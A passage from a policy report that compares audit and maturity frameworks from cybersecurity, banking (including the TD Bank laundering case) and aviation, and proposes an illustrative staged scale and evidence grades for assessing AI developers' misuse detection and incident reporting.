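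It is too early to know whether certified suppliers suffer fewer break-ins. Cybersecurity, which CMMC assesses, resembles misuse detection in that hackers adapt and a company may not notice a theft for months. CMMC can still use a fixed list because there is wide agreement on basic security measures, such as limiting who can log in and keeping logs. For misuse, an assessor could write a similar list for the parts that change little, requiring that every case have a number, a date and a named decision-maker, and that someone review dismissed flags. But a fixed list of fraud signals would be out of date almost at once. Even security lists change faster than the rules based on them. CMMC started with NIST's 2020 list although NIST had replaced it in May 2024.

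### SIM3: how formally a team works

Many governments and companies have a computer security incident response team, which receives reports of intrusions and helps to contain them. The Security Incident Management Maturity Model (SIM3) scores such a team from 0 to 4 on each of 44 parameters. According to slides from the Open CSIRT Foundation (2019), which maintains the model, there are ten parameters on organisation, seven on people, ten on tools and seventeen on processes.

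A developer's rule for calling the police shows how the scores work. The score is 0 if nobody has thought about the matter, 1 if experienced staff know what to do but nobody has written it down, 2 if the rule is written in the team's internal notes, and 3 if the head of the team has formally approved it. The score is 4 if managers above the team also have the rule assessed regularly.

None of the first three steps requires proof that anyone has followed the rule. A team that ignored a signed procedure could score 3, while a team whose staff made the right decision every time from memory would score 1. Only a score of 4 requires a regular check, and managers could do that check by rereading the procedure. ISO/IEC 33020 assesses performance first and documentation later, which suits an audit of misuse detection much better.

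Teams can use SIM3 to assess themselves, or they can apply for certification. Pyznar's *SIM3* (2019) describes certification by a European network of response teams. The network sets a minimum for each of the 44 parameters and requires an audit. Forty teams held the certificate at the time. Teams must renew it every three years, according to S-CURE and PRESECURE's *SIM3 Reference Model* (2015). ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, added three stages of its own to the model, and its *Handbook for CSIRTs* (2017) combines them with self-assessment and review by other teams. None of these accounts gives evidence that teams with higher scores contain intrusions faster.

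SIM3's most useful idea for AI developers is the profile, a set of minimum scores for a particular purpose. The Open CSIRT Foundation's *SIM3 mentoring* (2023) contrasts profiles that set a threshold for certification or for joining an international forum with the EU agency's profile, which sets out steps for improvement. An AI audit could likewise ask every developer the same questions but require higher scores from those whose models can give dangerous help with biology or hacking.

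Response teams also warn one another about intrusions, so a team often learns from outsiders what it missed. Developers mostly lack this kind of help. WhatsApp did give OpenAI a lead on the Cambodian scam network, but that depended on WhatsApp noticing the scam and choosing to pass it on.

### ISO/IEC 25389: the closest subject and the loosest requirements

The Safe Framework is the only one of the six written for people who deal with users' harmful conduct online. The Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry group, prepared it, and it became an international standard as ISO/IEC's *Information technology — The safe framework* (2025). Its five commitments cover product development, governance, enforcement, improvement and transparency. The partnership's director, David Sullivan, said in an interview with Tews (2026), *Building a Global Standard for Trust and Safety*, that the commitments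 are accompanied by about 35 example practices, which he described as neither exhaustive nor exclusive.

A company can assess a whole organisation or a single product. It first chooses one of three depths of assessment, L1 to L3, based on its size, the product's impact and other business factors. The levels describe how thorough the assessment is, not how well the company performs, so an L3 assessment may well reveal poor practice. The partnership's first round of company assessments, in 2022, rated performance on a five-level scale from "ad hoc" to "optimized". The assessment has five steps: discover, identify, assess, test and report.

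The company normally does all this itself. The standard is for internal use and does not cover public reporting. eco's *Applying the DTSP Safe Framework to Hosting, Registries, and Registrars* (2026) summarises a webinar for internet infrastructure companies, where the partnership's speakers presented the standard as guidance rather than a certification scheme. Public evidence on whether well-rated platforms have less abuse is hard to find, partly because the ratings are private.

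Platforms face many of the same difficulties as AI developers. Abusers adapt, much abuse goes unreported, and practices need frequent revision. The standard deals with this by keeping its commitments fixed and letting companies choose their own practices. That flexibility makes it a weak basis for comparing companies, because two with very different practices could both claim to meet the commitment on enforcement. An outside assessor would need to add specific requirements, especially for case records and referrals, which have no commitment of their own.

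The depth of an AI audit should depend mainly on what the model can do and who can use it, rather than on the developer's size. Sullivan argued at the webinar that small providers have the same responsibility as large ones but may use lighter assessments. That seems reasonable for a small web host, but a developer with 50 employees may run a model that could help someone make a pathogen, and a light assessment of that developer's misuse detection would be a mistake.

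### Independent testing at banks

A bank's financial crime team works much like an AI developer's misuse team. Automated rules search transactions for suspicious patterns and raise alerts. Analysts review the alerts, dismiss most and pass some on for investigation. If the bank has reason to suspect a crime, it files a suspicious activity report with the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a bureau of the US Treasury, generally within 30 days of detecting the facts that prompted the report. Banks must also report cash transactions above $10,000 within 15 days, whether or not they look suspicious.

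US law requires every bank to have an anti-money-laundering programme with five parts: internal controls, a responsible officer, staff training, checks on customers, and independent testing. The bank's internal audit department or an outside firm may do the testing, as long as it doesn't run the programme. Testing usually takes place every 12 to 18 months. Testers sample alerts, investigations and reports, and check the settings of the monitoring system. The law sets no maturity levels. Testers list deficiencies, and government examiners later review both the programme and the testing.

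Anti-money-laundering auditing is the best fit of the six methods on two of the five questions. Money launderers adapt constantly, and a single national authority receives the banks' reports, although banks have long complained that they hear little about which ones were useful. The required parts of a bank's program are settled, but the patterns to look for keep changing. Missed cases sometimes come to light because police trace criminal money back to a bank that still has the transaction records. By contrast, an AI developer that deletes conversations after 30 days can't apply a better classifier to last year's traffic.

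Nobody knows how much laundered money passes through banks with good test results, so there is no reliable way to tell whether the testing works overall, but there is good evidence of how it can fail.

### TD Bank: adequate on paper

On 10 October 2024, TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the United States, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money and to fail to maintain a proper anti-money-laundering programme or file accurate cash reports. The bank and its parent company agreed to pay over $1.8 billion in criminal penalties and accept an independent monitor for three years, according to the IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024). Civil penalties brought the total to about $3 billion.

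The bank admitted the facts in the Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which describes parts of its programme as having "appeared adequate on paper". It had a responsible officer with relevant credentials, policies against money laundering and terrorist financing, and an automated monitoring system with about 40 rules. But from January 2018 to April 2024 the system did not screen 92 per cent of the bank's transactions. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth $18.3 trillion, which was 74 per cent of the total value. The bank had left out all domestic electronic transfers between banks, most cheques and many other types of transaction. Many of the unscreened payments were low-risk, but the bank had not systematically reviewed its decision to exclude them since 2008.

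An assessor who read only the documents could have come away with a good impression on several points:

| What the documents or officials' statements indicated | What happened in operation |
|---|---|
| From August 2020, two monitoring rules covered Zelle, a service for payments between individuals | The rules' thresholds were so high that Zelle activity effectively could not reach them |
| A senior official told an oversight committee that staff looked below every rule's threshold for missed cases | From 2018 to 2022, staff tested the thresholds of only one of about 40 rules |
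| The bank regularly updated its list of high-risk countries | The rules used a shorter list that staff did not update after 2013 |
| In 2017, 2018 and 2019, managers told the regulator that rules for high-risk customers were in development | The bank never introduced the required monitoring |

The bank's Zelle rules raised an alert when a customer had more than $10,000 in deposits or $9,000 in transfers over five days, but the bank capped a customer's personal Zelle activity at $10,000 over 30 days. When executives told the regulator in July 2021 that they had "scenario based monitoring" of Zelle, a document would have supported that claim. Testing the rules on a few made-up customers with typical suspicious Zelle payments would have shown in an afternoon that the rules missed such payments.

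An assessor could have found the larger gap only by comparing the number of transactions in the bank's ledger with the number that entered the monitoring system. The same comparison works at an AI developer. A company may truthfully claim to monitor for misuse even if its classifiers skip one interface or read only the first part of long conversations. The assessor can ask how many requests the company served on a given day and how many of them each classifier scored.

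Reading documents would have revealed part of the problem. In 2013 the bank's regulator called for a procedure for creating new monitoring rules, but internal auditors found in 2020, and again in 2021, that the bank still didn't have one. Outside consultants had also reported weaknesses. Part of the failure was that managers left known problems unsolved, largely to keep costs flat. An assessor should begin with the findings of earlier audits and ask for proof that each problem was fixed.

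In its *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2024), the Treasury bureau FinCEN found that the bank's internal auditors had also fallen short. When they tested the bank's process for assessing risk, they checked whether controls existed but not whether staff used them properly, and they did not adequately test which transactions the system covered. The OCC (2024), the bank's main federal regulator, listed independent testing among the programme's deficiencies. Beyond what it had admitted in its guilty plea, the bank neither admitted nor denied either agency's findings.

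Ordinary employees knew more than the paperwork showed. In February 2021, a branch employee saw that one group had bought more than $1 million in bank cheques with cash in a single day and asked how that was not money laundering. A back-office colleague replied, "oh it 100% is". Attorney General Merrick Garland recounted the exchange when the Department of Justice announced the plea. FinCEN adds that investigators told branch staff to stop sending internal reports about some customers for up to six months, and that some staff took this to mean the activity was acceptable. Interviews with a few branch employees would probably have revealed this. The equivalent at an AI developer would be interviewing the reviewers who read flags all day, without their managers present.

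Three laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank. The leader of the largest network had tried several banks and put most of his money through TD because its policies were by far the most permissive. People who misuse AI models can also compare developers, so a developer with weak detection may attract more misuse.

### Safety management in aviation

International rules require airlines and many other aviation companies to run a safety management system, a structured way of finding hazards, reducing risks and checking the results. The International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, divides these systems into four components containing twelve elements. National regulators assess each company's system, and companies often assess their own between those reviews.

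Several regulators share an evaluation method with four ratings for each item. An item is "present" if the company has documented it, "suitable" if it fits the company's size and work, "operating" if staff use it and it produces results, and "effective" if it achieves its aim. An inspector can judge the first two mainly from documents, but the other two require interviews, observation and records of real events. TD Bank's Zelle rules were present, and they were operating in the sense that the system applied them to payments, but they were neither suitable nor effective. The following sections use a staged scale for AI developers that makes similar distinctions.

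Fatal accidents are so rare that one airline's record is too little to judge by, which makes it hard to confirm that airlines with better ratings are safer. Inspectors look instead at smaller events, such as unstable landings. They have many of these to study because flight recorders capture them whether or not the crew reports them. Serious accidents lead to public investigations. Good practice is well established and changes slowly, and regulators send lessons back to the companies.

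Unlike people who misuse AI, aviation hazards don't adapt to the controls, except for sabotage and terrorism, which other rules cover. An airline that records no unstable landings for two years has probably improved, but a low incident count at an AI developer may only reflect weak detection. Assessors can therefore use aviation's four ratings but not its reliance on falling event numbers.

### How rewards change what people report

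Banking and aviation both depend on reports, but their incentives for reporting differ. A US bank can face heavy penalties for failing to report a suspicious customer but almost none for reporting an innocent one, and the law protects it from lawsuits by the customer. Cautious compliance officers therefore file when in doubt. This defensive reporting helps explain why FinCEN received about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports in the 2023 fiscal year.

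*A Theory of "Crying Wolf"* (Takáts, 2011) presents an economic model in which excessive fines for missed reports lead banks to report so many transactions that the authority can no longer tell which ones matter. Suppose a police unit can read 2,000 reports from AI developers a year. If it receives 1,000, of which 100 concern real plans for violence, it can read them all and find all 100. If fear of fines leads developers to send 20,000, of which 130 are real, and the unit cannot sort them, it will read a tenth and find about 13, even though developers reported more real plans. The police will also have received private conversations from nearly 20,000 people who were planning nothing.

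Penalties don't always lead to too many reports. According to FinCEN, TD Bank filed over 6,000 suspicious activity reports late because it didn't pay for enough staff to review its alerts. A company that spends less on detection also has fewer suspicions to report. The same company can even over-report and under-report, for example if it refers every violent remark its classifier catches but never looks for fraud.

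Aviation offers protection in return for reports. Since 1976 NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System, where pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can report their own mistakes and other hazards. NASA removes names before sharing what it learns. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and reports it within ten days, the aviation regulator generally imposes no fine or suspension, provided the pilot has no recent violations. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, many about near misses that would otherwise have stayed private.

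People are more likely to file these reports when they fear that someone saw the mistake, so the totals don't measure how often mistakes happen. But each report tends to contain an honest account of what went wrong, which a defensive report from a bank may lack.

Banks report on their customers, while pilots often report on themselves. AI developers need both kinds of report, but with different incentives. The sampling of police referrals described earlier removes the incentive to report too many users. The aviation approach is better for a developer's own mistakes. A reviewer who dismissed a flag that later proved serious, for example, should be able to report the error without punishment, ideally to someone outside the team. Extending the same protection to whole companies would be riskier. A developer that had knowingly cut its detection budget could escape the penalty by reporting the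 resulting failures, unless the scheme excluded deliberate neglect as firmly as aviation excludes deliberate violations.

### What carries over

Several of these methods produce ratings or certificates that last three years. A developer may replace its models several times in that period, so a better fit is Brundage and colleagues' proposal, in which auditors state the conditions under which each finding holds and the finding lapses when those conditions change.

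| Method | Take over unchanged | Alter | Does not transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMMI and ISO/IEC 33020 | Separate ratings for each process; full achievement of lower levels before a higher one | Process descriptions, which need content on misuse | One maturity level for the whole company; reliance on later testing to reveal what the process missed |
| CMMC | Examining, interviewing and testing; no drafts as evidence; a yearly statement by a senior official | The list of requirements, limited to practices that change slowly | A long fixed list of technical controls; three-year certificates |
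| SIM3 | Profiles that set different minimum scores for different purposes | The levels, so that proof of use comes before formal approval | The network of teams that tell one another about missed incidents |
| ISO/IEC 25389 | The five commitments, as a check that the audit has left nothing out | Depth of assessment, which should depend on the model's capabilities more than the company's size; specific requirements for records and referrals | Private self-assessment as the only check |
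| Independent testing at banks | Comparing total activity with monitored activity; looking below alert thresholds; following up old findings | Rules on keeping data, so that assessors can search past traffic again; penalties that also count unnecessary reports | One authority that receives nearly all reports; police inquiries that regularly uncover missed cases |
| Aviation safety management | The distinction between present, suitable, operating and effective | Protected confidential reporting, for staff first, with deliberate neglect excluded | Falling event numbers as a sign of success; recorders and accident investigations that reveal what nobody reported |

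## Building a staged scale with graded requirements

The scale below adapts the borrowed parts to misuse detection and incident reporting. It is only an illustration, and nobody has tested its figures on a real developer, so assessors should expect to adjust them.

Each row of the table is one of the five areas. Stages are cumulative, so a developer reaches stage 3 in an area only if it also meets the requirements for stages 1 and 2. The table omits stage 0 (absent or not shown). Bold type marks core requirements, which a developer must meet before the assessor can award the stage. Where a cell mentions a sample, the assessor draws 93 items at random and allows one failure. This is one of the two rules worked out earlier for police referrals. If there are fewer than 93 items, the assessor reads them all and allows failures in up to 5 per cent.

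| Area | 1: ad hoc | 2: defined | 3: operating | 4: measured and independently tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection | **In the past 90 days, staff have acted on at least one flag.** | **A current list gives every access route, the types of misuse the developer looks for on it, and any traffic it does not check.** Each classifier threshold has a named owner and a written reason. | **On ten randomly chosen days, classifiers scored at least 99 per cent of requests on every route in the audit's scope.** In a sample of flags, the log gives the threshold and classifier version in force. | **At least twice a year, the developer estimates how much misuse its flags miss. An outsider's seeded tests raise a flag in at least 80 per cent of attempts for each listed type of misuse.** |
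| Investigation | **In the past 90 days, a person has investigated at least one flag and written down a conclusion.** | **A written procedure says when reviewers must open a case and how quickly they must act at each level of severity.** It names who may restrict or ban an account. | **In a sample of cases and a separate sample of dismissed flags, reviewers followed the procedure and met its time limits.** In a sample of misuse incidents, investigators searched for linked accounts. | **An outsider re-decides new samples without seeing the original decisions, agrees on at least 90 per cent of the cases, and finds no more than one wrongly dismissed flag.** The developer measures how many banned users return. |
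| Case records | **Staff can produce dated notes on at least one case from the past 90 days.** | **A single case register has required fields for dates, severity, decisions, decision-makers and actions.** A written rule says when to merge cases. | **In a sample of accounts that staff banned for misuse, every ban leads to a complete entry in the register.** Staff made each entry within two working days of the event. | **The developer measures missing and late entries every quarter. An outsider checks a sample of entries against system logs and finds the dates and actions correct.** |
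| Outside reporting | **In the past 12 months, staff have reported a case outside the company or recorded why a serious case did not need it.** | **Written criteria, named decision-makers and deadlines exist for each type of recipient.** The criteria explain how the developer reads unclear terms in the reporting laws. | **In a sample of serious cases, the files show that staff applied the criteria and, where they decided to report, met the deadline.** | **The developer measures missed and late reports every quarter. An outsider re-decides a sample of serious cases, and staff had reported at least 95 per cent of those the outsider would report.** The outsider also agrees with at least 90 per cent of a sample of referrals. |
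| Learning from cases | **In the past 12 months, staff have changed a safeguard because of a misuse incident or near miss.** | **A written rule says which cases need a review, who leads it and when it is due.** | **In a sample of cases that needed a review, staff finished it on time and gave every agreed change an owner and a deadline.** No agreed change is more than 90 days overdue. | **An outsider repeats the misuse behind ten randomly chosen changes, and the new safeguards detect or block it in at least eight.** |

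The developer in the invented fraud case is at stage 1 for outside reporting because its message to the fraud unit depended on one employee's contacts. To reach stage 2, it needs a page or two stating which frauds it reports, to which authority, who decides and by when. At stage 3, case files show that staff follow those pages even when the employee with the contacts is on holiday. Because a well-kept file can still record a bad decision, stage 4 requires an outsider to read serious cases without knowing what staff decided.

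Every stage 1 requirement concerns something staff have done. A developer that has many written policies but has not acted on them therefore stays at stage 0, though it could score well under SIM3.

Some developers will say that a requirement doesn't apply because they had no serious cases to report. The Code of Federal Regulations' *CMMC Scoring Methodology* counts a requirement that doesn't apply as met. That makes sense for a defence supplier with no public website, which doesn't need to separate one from its internal network. But an AI developer may have found no serious cases because its detection is weak, and the same rule would reward it for that. The assessor should instead give staff an invented case, watch how they handle it, and state in the report that the rating for that requirement is based on an exercise.

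### Wording that two assessors will read alike

Suppose an early draft of the detection row required only that the developer "has robust monitoring". A hypothetical developer serves 10 million requests a day, 6 million through its own app and 4 million through an API. Its fraud classifier covers only the app. One assessor might see a busy dashboard and pass the developer, while another might notice that the classifier doesn't cover the API and fail it.

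The first step is to replace a quality, such as "robust", with an action, such as "The developer runs a fraud classifier on users' requests." *Evolving AI Risk Management* (Dotan, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, 2024) follows this rule in a questionnaire based on a US government framework for AI risk. Its statements describe concrete actions, such as evaluating and documenting bias, and avoid claims such as "Our AI systems are fair". The two assessors now agree about the fraud classifier, but they both pass a developer that doesn't run it on 40 per cent of its traffic.

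With an amount and a period added, the requirement becomes "The developer's fraud classifier scores at least 99 per cent of requests each day." The assessors disagree again. On the day they examine, the classifier scored 5.99 million requests. One assessor divides this by the 6 million requests that entered the monitoring system and gets 99.8 per cent. The other divides it by all 10 million requests and gets 59.9 per cent.

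The final version names the records, the calculation and the treatment of doubtful items:

> The fraud classifier scored at least 99 per cent of the requests in the server log for each route in scope, on each of ten days that the assessor picks at random from the past 90. A request counts as scored only if the classifier read all of it and logged the result.

Both assessors now fail the developer for the same reason. The table only has room for a short version of each requirement, so an assessor would need a worksheet with the full wording.

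A precisely worded requirement can still measure the wrong thing. For this reason, the table's stage 4 requirement for outside reporting counts only the cases that the outsider would report. If it instead required the outsider to agree with at least 90 per cent of all the developer's decisions, a developer that reported nothing could pass. For example, if 40 of 1,000 serious cases should lead to a report, that developer would make the right decision in the other 960 and score 96 per cent.

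A scale also needs a rule for combining several statements into one finding. The NHS version of the UK's Cyber Assessment Framework uses a strict one. A health organisation's incident response plan is "not achieved" if any one of several listed faults is present, such as the plan not being in writing, and "achieved" only if every statement on a separate list is true. The rule for combining statements is clear, but assessors could easily disagree about whether some of the statements are true, such as the listed fault that relevant staff do not understand the plan well. They would disagree less if they asked ten randomly chosen reviewers how they would handle an invented threat and counted how many gave the plan's answer.

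Dotan and colleagues expect large differences between evaluators and regard this subjectivity as a feature, since they aim to help companies discuss and improve their own work. A reasoned opinion may be enough for that purpose. An outside audit used to compare developers needs more consistent ratings, because a one-stage gap between two developers might only mean that different assessors rated them.

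### Gates or points

Findings can count as gates, which a developer must pass to reach a stage, or as points, which add up to a total. Two published scales each use one of these methods almost entirely.

The Beijing-based World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (dated November 2026) rates 24 countries in tiers. For AI incident reporting, researchers answered six yes-or-no questions about each country, which gets the highest tier whose conditions it meets. They asked whether the country has an official reporting channel, a legal duty to report, reporting rules that cover near misses, and formal arrangements for sharing incident information; whether it has, since 2024, published official records of handling specific incidents; and whether it has officially responded to incidents listed in public databases.

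| Tier | Conditions for a country's AI incident reporting |
|---|---|
| S | Channel, legal duty, sharing arrangements and handling records, plus either near-miss coverage or official responses |
| A | Channel, legal duty and handling records |
| B | Any one of channel, legal duty or sharing arrangements; or both handling records and official responses |
| C | Either handling records or official responses |
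| D | Neither |

Six of the 24 countries reached S or A. Both tiers require records of real incidents, and the report distinguishes adopting a rule from implementing it. The requirements for the lower tiers work less well. A country with a reporting channel gets a B even if there is no sign that anyone has used it, while a country whose officials have dealt with real incidents without a formal arrangement gets a C. A country can also reach the top tier without covering near misses. The researchers relied on public information up to 31 August 2026, so a "no" means only that they found no evidence.

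Two years earlier, Reuel, Connolly and colleagues (2024), in *Responsible AI in the Global Context*, used a five-level scale worth 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 points. They surveyed senior executives at 1,000 large organisations, before any of the state reporting laws existed, and treated incident response as part of cybersecurity. At level 1, a company is unaware of AI-related security risks, and at level 2 it is aware of them but has taken no measures. At level 3, it uses its existing security policies ad hoc when an AI incident occurs. Level 4 requires a clear response plan written for AI incidents, and level 5 adds measures for finding weaknesses, such as model audits and adversarial testing.

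A company's overall organisational score is the average of its points on eight questions. If it scored 100 on seven and 0 on cybersecurity, its average would be 87.5, on the border between the top two overall levels. An executive could report that the company was unaware of any AI security risk and still see it rated "managed" or "optimized". For technical safeguards, the survey asked only about risks that the executive had called relevant, so a company that failed to recognise a risk might not be asked about its safeguards against it.

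Neither scale measures whether people report the incidents they should, how late the reports arrive, or whether the response is effective. A country could therefore reach tier A even if its official channel receives reports of only one incident in a hundred, and a company could reach level 4 with a plan that nobody has read. Neither method has an outsider decide cases a second time, so stage 4 of the illustrative scale requires this for investigation and outside reporting.

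CMMC combines points with gates, and its scoring shows why points alone are risky. By the figures in the Department of Defense's *CMMC Alignment NIST Standards*, a supplier that failed four of the most heavily weighted requirements would still have 90 points, two more than it needs to pass. Each of those requirements is worth five points, the weight the regulation assigns when a failure could lead to "significant exploitation of the network" or the theft of protected information. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Plan of Action and Milestones requirements* prevents such a pass with a gate. A supplier can pass conditionally only if every requirement it has left open is worth one point, with a narrow exception. Another gate applies before any points are counted, because assessors can't complete an assessment if the supplier has no up-to-date security plan describing its systems.

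In the illustrative scale, gates determine a developer's stage. A developer that meets the core requirements but misses a requirement in ordinary type receives the stage provisionally. It drops back if it doesn't fix the gap within 180 days, a period borrowed from CMMC. Points can only record progress between stages.

With gates, a narrow miss has the same effect as a complete failure. A developer whose classifiers scored 98.9 per cent of requests on one of the ten days stays at stage 2, as does a developer that has never measured its coverage. The report should therefore print the figure beside the stage. A badly chosen gate also does more damage than a badly chosen item on a points scale, so the core requirements should be limited to two kinds. The first is anything the assessor needs in order to test the rest, such as the list of access routes and the case register. The second is anything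 whose absence could let serious misuse continue however well everything else works, such as running a classifier on all traffic.

### One overall stage or a profile of five

A single overall stage is easy to quote in a contract or a law, and it puts pressure on a company to fix its weakest area. A separate stage for each area is more useful to the people making the fixes. CMMI offers both, and the CMMI Institute describes capability levels that apply to individual practice areas. The US Department of Energy's *Cybersecurity Capability Maturity Model (C2M2) Program* describes a model with more than 350 practices in ten domains. A power company can be at level 1 in one domain and level 3 in another, according to Industrial Cyber's *DOE rolls out version 2.1 of its C2M2 model*, but to earn a level in any domain it must perform every practice at that level and below.

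The illustrative scale also reports a profile. For example, a developer might be at stage 3 for detection and investigation, stage 2 for case records, and stage 1 for outside reporting and learning from cases. A single cumulative level would place it at stage 1, the same as a developer at stage 1 throughout. The profile shows that the first developer finds and investigates misuse competently but does not report it outside the company in any organised way. Dotan and colleagues use separate scores similarly. They suggest that a company that is strong on governance but weak on identifying, measuring and managing risks may have policies that it has largely not put into practice.

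Some readers will want a single score anyway, but an average is a poor choice because the areas depend on one another. A developer at stage 4 in four areas and stage 0 in outside reporting averages 3.2, while one at stage 3 in all five averages 3.0. The first developer scores higher, even though it would tell no one outside the company about a planned shooting it had detected, investigated and recorded. Averaging also gives equal weight to moving from stage 1 to stage 2, which may take a week of writing, and moving from stage 3 to stage 4, which may take a year.

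Using the lowest area avoids both problems, but a single rating error can then change the overall result. If an assessor has a 10 per cent chance of rating any one area a stage too low, independently of the others, a developer that is truly at stage 3 in all five areas would get an overall result of 2 about 41 per cent of the time. Using the lowest area also gives no credit for improvement in the others. If a summary is unavoidable, the lowest area is still the better choice, provided that the full profile appears next to it and someone checks the lowest rating before publication.

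### Whether demands should rise with capability and users

Holding every developer to the same stage would be simple and would discourage argument over categories, but it would require too much of some developers or too little of others.

ISO/IEC's *The safe framework* (2025) sets the depth of a platform's assessment using thresholds that suit very large companies. An organisation counts as small if it has less than €25 billion in revenue and fewer than 10,000 employees working on the products under assessment. User volume counts as low if the platform has fewer than 100 million active registered users a month. A questionnaire measures risk, using factors such as the product's features and the ages of its audience. These inputs make sense for a social network, where harm grows with the audience, but they don't measure what an AI model can do.

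The illustrative scale instead follows SIM3's profiles, with the same questions for every developer and these minimum stages:

- Stage 2 in every area, if the developer has fewer than a million monthly users and evaluators have found no dangerous capabilities in its models.
- Stage 3 in every area, if it has a million monthly users or more.
- Stage 4 for detection and outside reporting, and stage 3 elsewhere, if evaluators judge that a model could give significant help with a mass-casualty weapon or a major cyberattack, however few people use it.

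Either more users or greater capability raises the minimum requirements, because they create different dangers. Fraud tends to grow with the number of users, but one user is enough for a biological attack. An unevaluated model should count as dangerous, since otherwise a developer could lower its obligations by skipping evaluations.

Any threshold gives companies a reason to stay just below it, and evaluators may disagree about what counts as significant help. Computing power, which the state laws use, is much easier to verify but is only a rough guide to what a model can do. A developer placed in the wrong group faces the wrong requirements, but the audit still produces the same profile for outsiders to compare with the rest, because the questions are the same for everyone.

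### Paperwork and frozen practice

Staged models have a reputation for rewarding documentation. Dotan and colleagues criticise earlier AI ethics models for assuming that every company follows the same path, often from policy to practice. A startup told them it feared its lack of written company-wide policies would overshadow the work it was doing.

That complaint applies to the illustrative scale too. A small team with excellent habits but nothing in writing stays at stage 1. This is acceptable because an assessor who samples the team's decisions needs written criteria to compare them with, and one page is enough. If the unwritten practice is sound, the assessor should say so beside the rating.

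Fixed stages can also preserve outdated methods. ISO/IEC's standard warns that rigid definitions of good practice are likely to be too broad or too narrow, or to have unintended effects. Revisions can be slow. The energy department issued version 1.1 of C2M2 in 2014 and version 2.0, with significant changes to reflect new technology and threats, in 2021. The fraud an AI developer has to detect could change completely several times in seven years.

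Requirements that specify an outcome are less prone to both problems. The *Cyber Assessment Framework 4.0* (CAF), from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, judges organisations mainly by outcomes and uses lists of good practice as indicators. UK Government Security's *Introduction to the CAF* says that the indicators are not a "tick-list" and that reviewers must consider alternative good practice if an organisation has evidence for it.

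The detection row needs such an exception because its stage 3 requirement is written for classifiers that score individual requests. Suppose a developer replaced them with a system that reviews each account's activity once a day, which might catch slow frauds that no single message reveals. The developer would fail the 99 per cent requirement even if its detection had improved. The assessor should accept the substitute if it covers the same traffic and does at least as well in the same seeded tests, and should publish the reasons so that the next assessor treats similar systems the same way.

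Developers can game measures of results too. Dotan and colleagues cite Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target. They think it applies to direct measures of harm as well as to measures of process. A developer could train its classifier on last year's seeded messages and pass this year's test without catching any more real fraud, so the outsider would have to write new messages each time.

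The scale can set expiry dates for requirements that are likely to become outdated. Requirements that name types of misuse or set percentages might last 12 months, while those covering the fields of the case register might last three years. A requirement should expire early if investigators find a common method of misuse that it doesn't cover. After a requirement expires, an assessor could still fail a developer on the old wording, but couldn't use it to award stage 3 or 4 until someone had reviewed it, so neglecting the scale would never make it easier to pass. Revising requirements makes ratings from different years harder to compare, because a developer may drop a stage when only the requirement has changed. To help readers compare them, the assessor can rate the developer under both versions for the first year after a revision and publish both results.

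## What evidence each stage needs, and how auditors get it

When a developer claims to meet every requirement for stage 3, the assessor has to decide what would count as proof. The illustrative scale uses four grades of evidence: the developer's statement, a document, sampled operating records, and the assessor's own test. The grades differ in how easily a developer could produce the evidence if the claim were false. Any developer can make a statement, and a document takes some work but can describe arrangements that nobody uses. Records that the assessor samples at random are harder to fake, because staff would have to falsify them without knowing which ones the assessor will read. Test results come from the assessor rather than the developer.

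### Matching grades to stages

Every stage needs more evidence than a statement. Stages 1 and 2 need at least a document, stage 3 needs sampled operating records, and stage 4 needs a test run by the assessor.

For outside reporting, for example, the rating stays at 0 if the only evidence is the head of safety saying that the company refers serious fraud to the police. A dated email to a fraud unit is enough for stage 1. Stage 2 also needs an approved policy that is in force, stage 3 needs case files that the assessor has drawn at random, and stage 4 needs an outsider's own decisions on a sample of cases.

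Records count as sampled only if the assessor draws them from a complete list. Case files the developer selects count only as documents. An earlier test by an outsider the developer hired also counts only as a document until the assessor has repeated part of it.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, lists three forms of non-public evidence it received when it reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot risk report: existing internal materials, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. On the illustrative scale, the internal materials would count as documents and the answers and interviews as statements, so similar evidence about misuse detection could not take a developer past stage 2.

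Staff statements are still useful. Staff can tell an assessor where to look, and some claims are hard to check any other way, such as the claim that the company has no second case register. The assessor should get these claims in writing from a named senior manager and list them in the report, so readers know which findings depend on them.

In their own tests, assessors can check controls one at a time or together. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Mitigations* (2025), testing safeguards separately locates weaknesses more precisely, while testing them together can reveal failures that occur even when each part works on its own. For example, a fraud classifier might flag every test message correctly, but a fault in the review queue might delete the flags before anyone reads them.

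### What each kind of evidence can prove

The table gives the highest stage that each item can support when the assessor has nothing stronger.

| Item | Grade and highest stage | What it proves | What it cannot prove | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews | Statement; none alone | How staff understand the rules and where they say they depart from them | How often they depart from them | Staff may rehearse answers or fear the consequences of honest ones |
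| Written procedures | Document; 2 | The developer has decided who does what, and by when | That staff follow the procedure or have read it | Someone may have written it the week before the audit |
| Staffing rotas | Document; 2 | How many reviewers the developer planned to have at each hour, and in which languages | That they came to work, or had time to read each flag | A rota may include trainees or people with other duties |
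| Detector change logs | Sampled records; 3 | Who changed a classifier or threshold, when and why | That the change caught more misuse | Staff may have made other changes through a tool that keeps no log |
| Case files | Sampled records; 3 | What reviewers looked at, what they decided and how long they took | Anything about misuse that nobody flagged | Staff may have added the reasons after they knew the outcome |
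| Minutes of referral decisions | Sampled records; 3 | Who decided and which criterion they applied | That anyone sent the report, or that every serious case reached the meeting | Minutes may leave out disagreement |
| Copies of reports sent | Sampled records; 3 | What the developer told an authority | That it reported every case it should have | A folder of excellent reports contains no trace of the missing ones, and some may be unsent drafts |
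| Observed shifts | Sampled records, if the assessor picks the shift at short notice; 3 | How reviewers handle real flags with the tools and workload they have | What happens on other shifts | People take more care when someone is watching |
| Seeded tests | Assessor's own test; 4 | Whether anyone detects and handles the test case | That the developer would catch misuse of a different kind | Staff may recognise the test |

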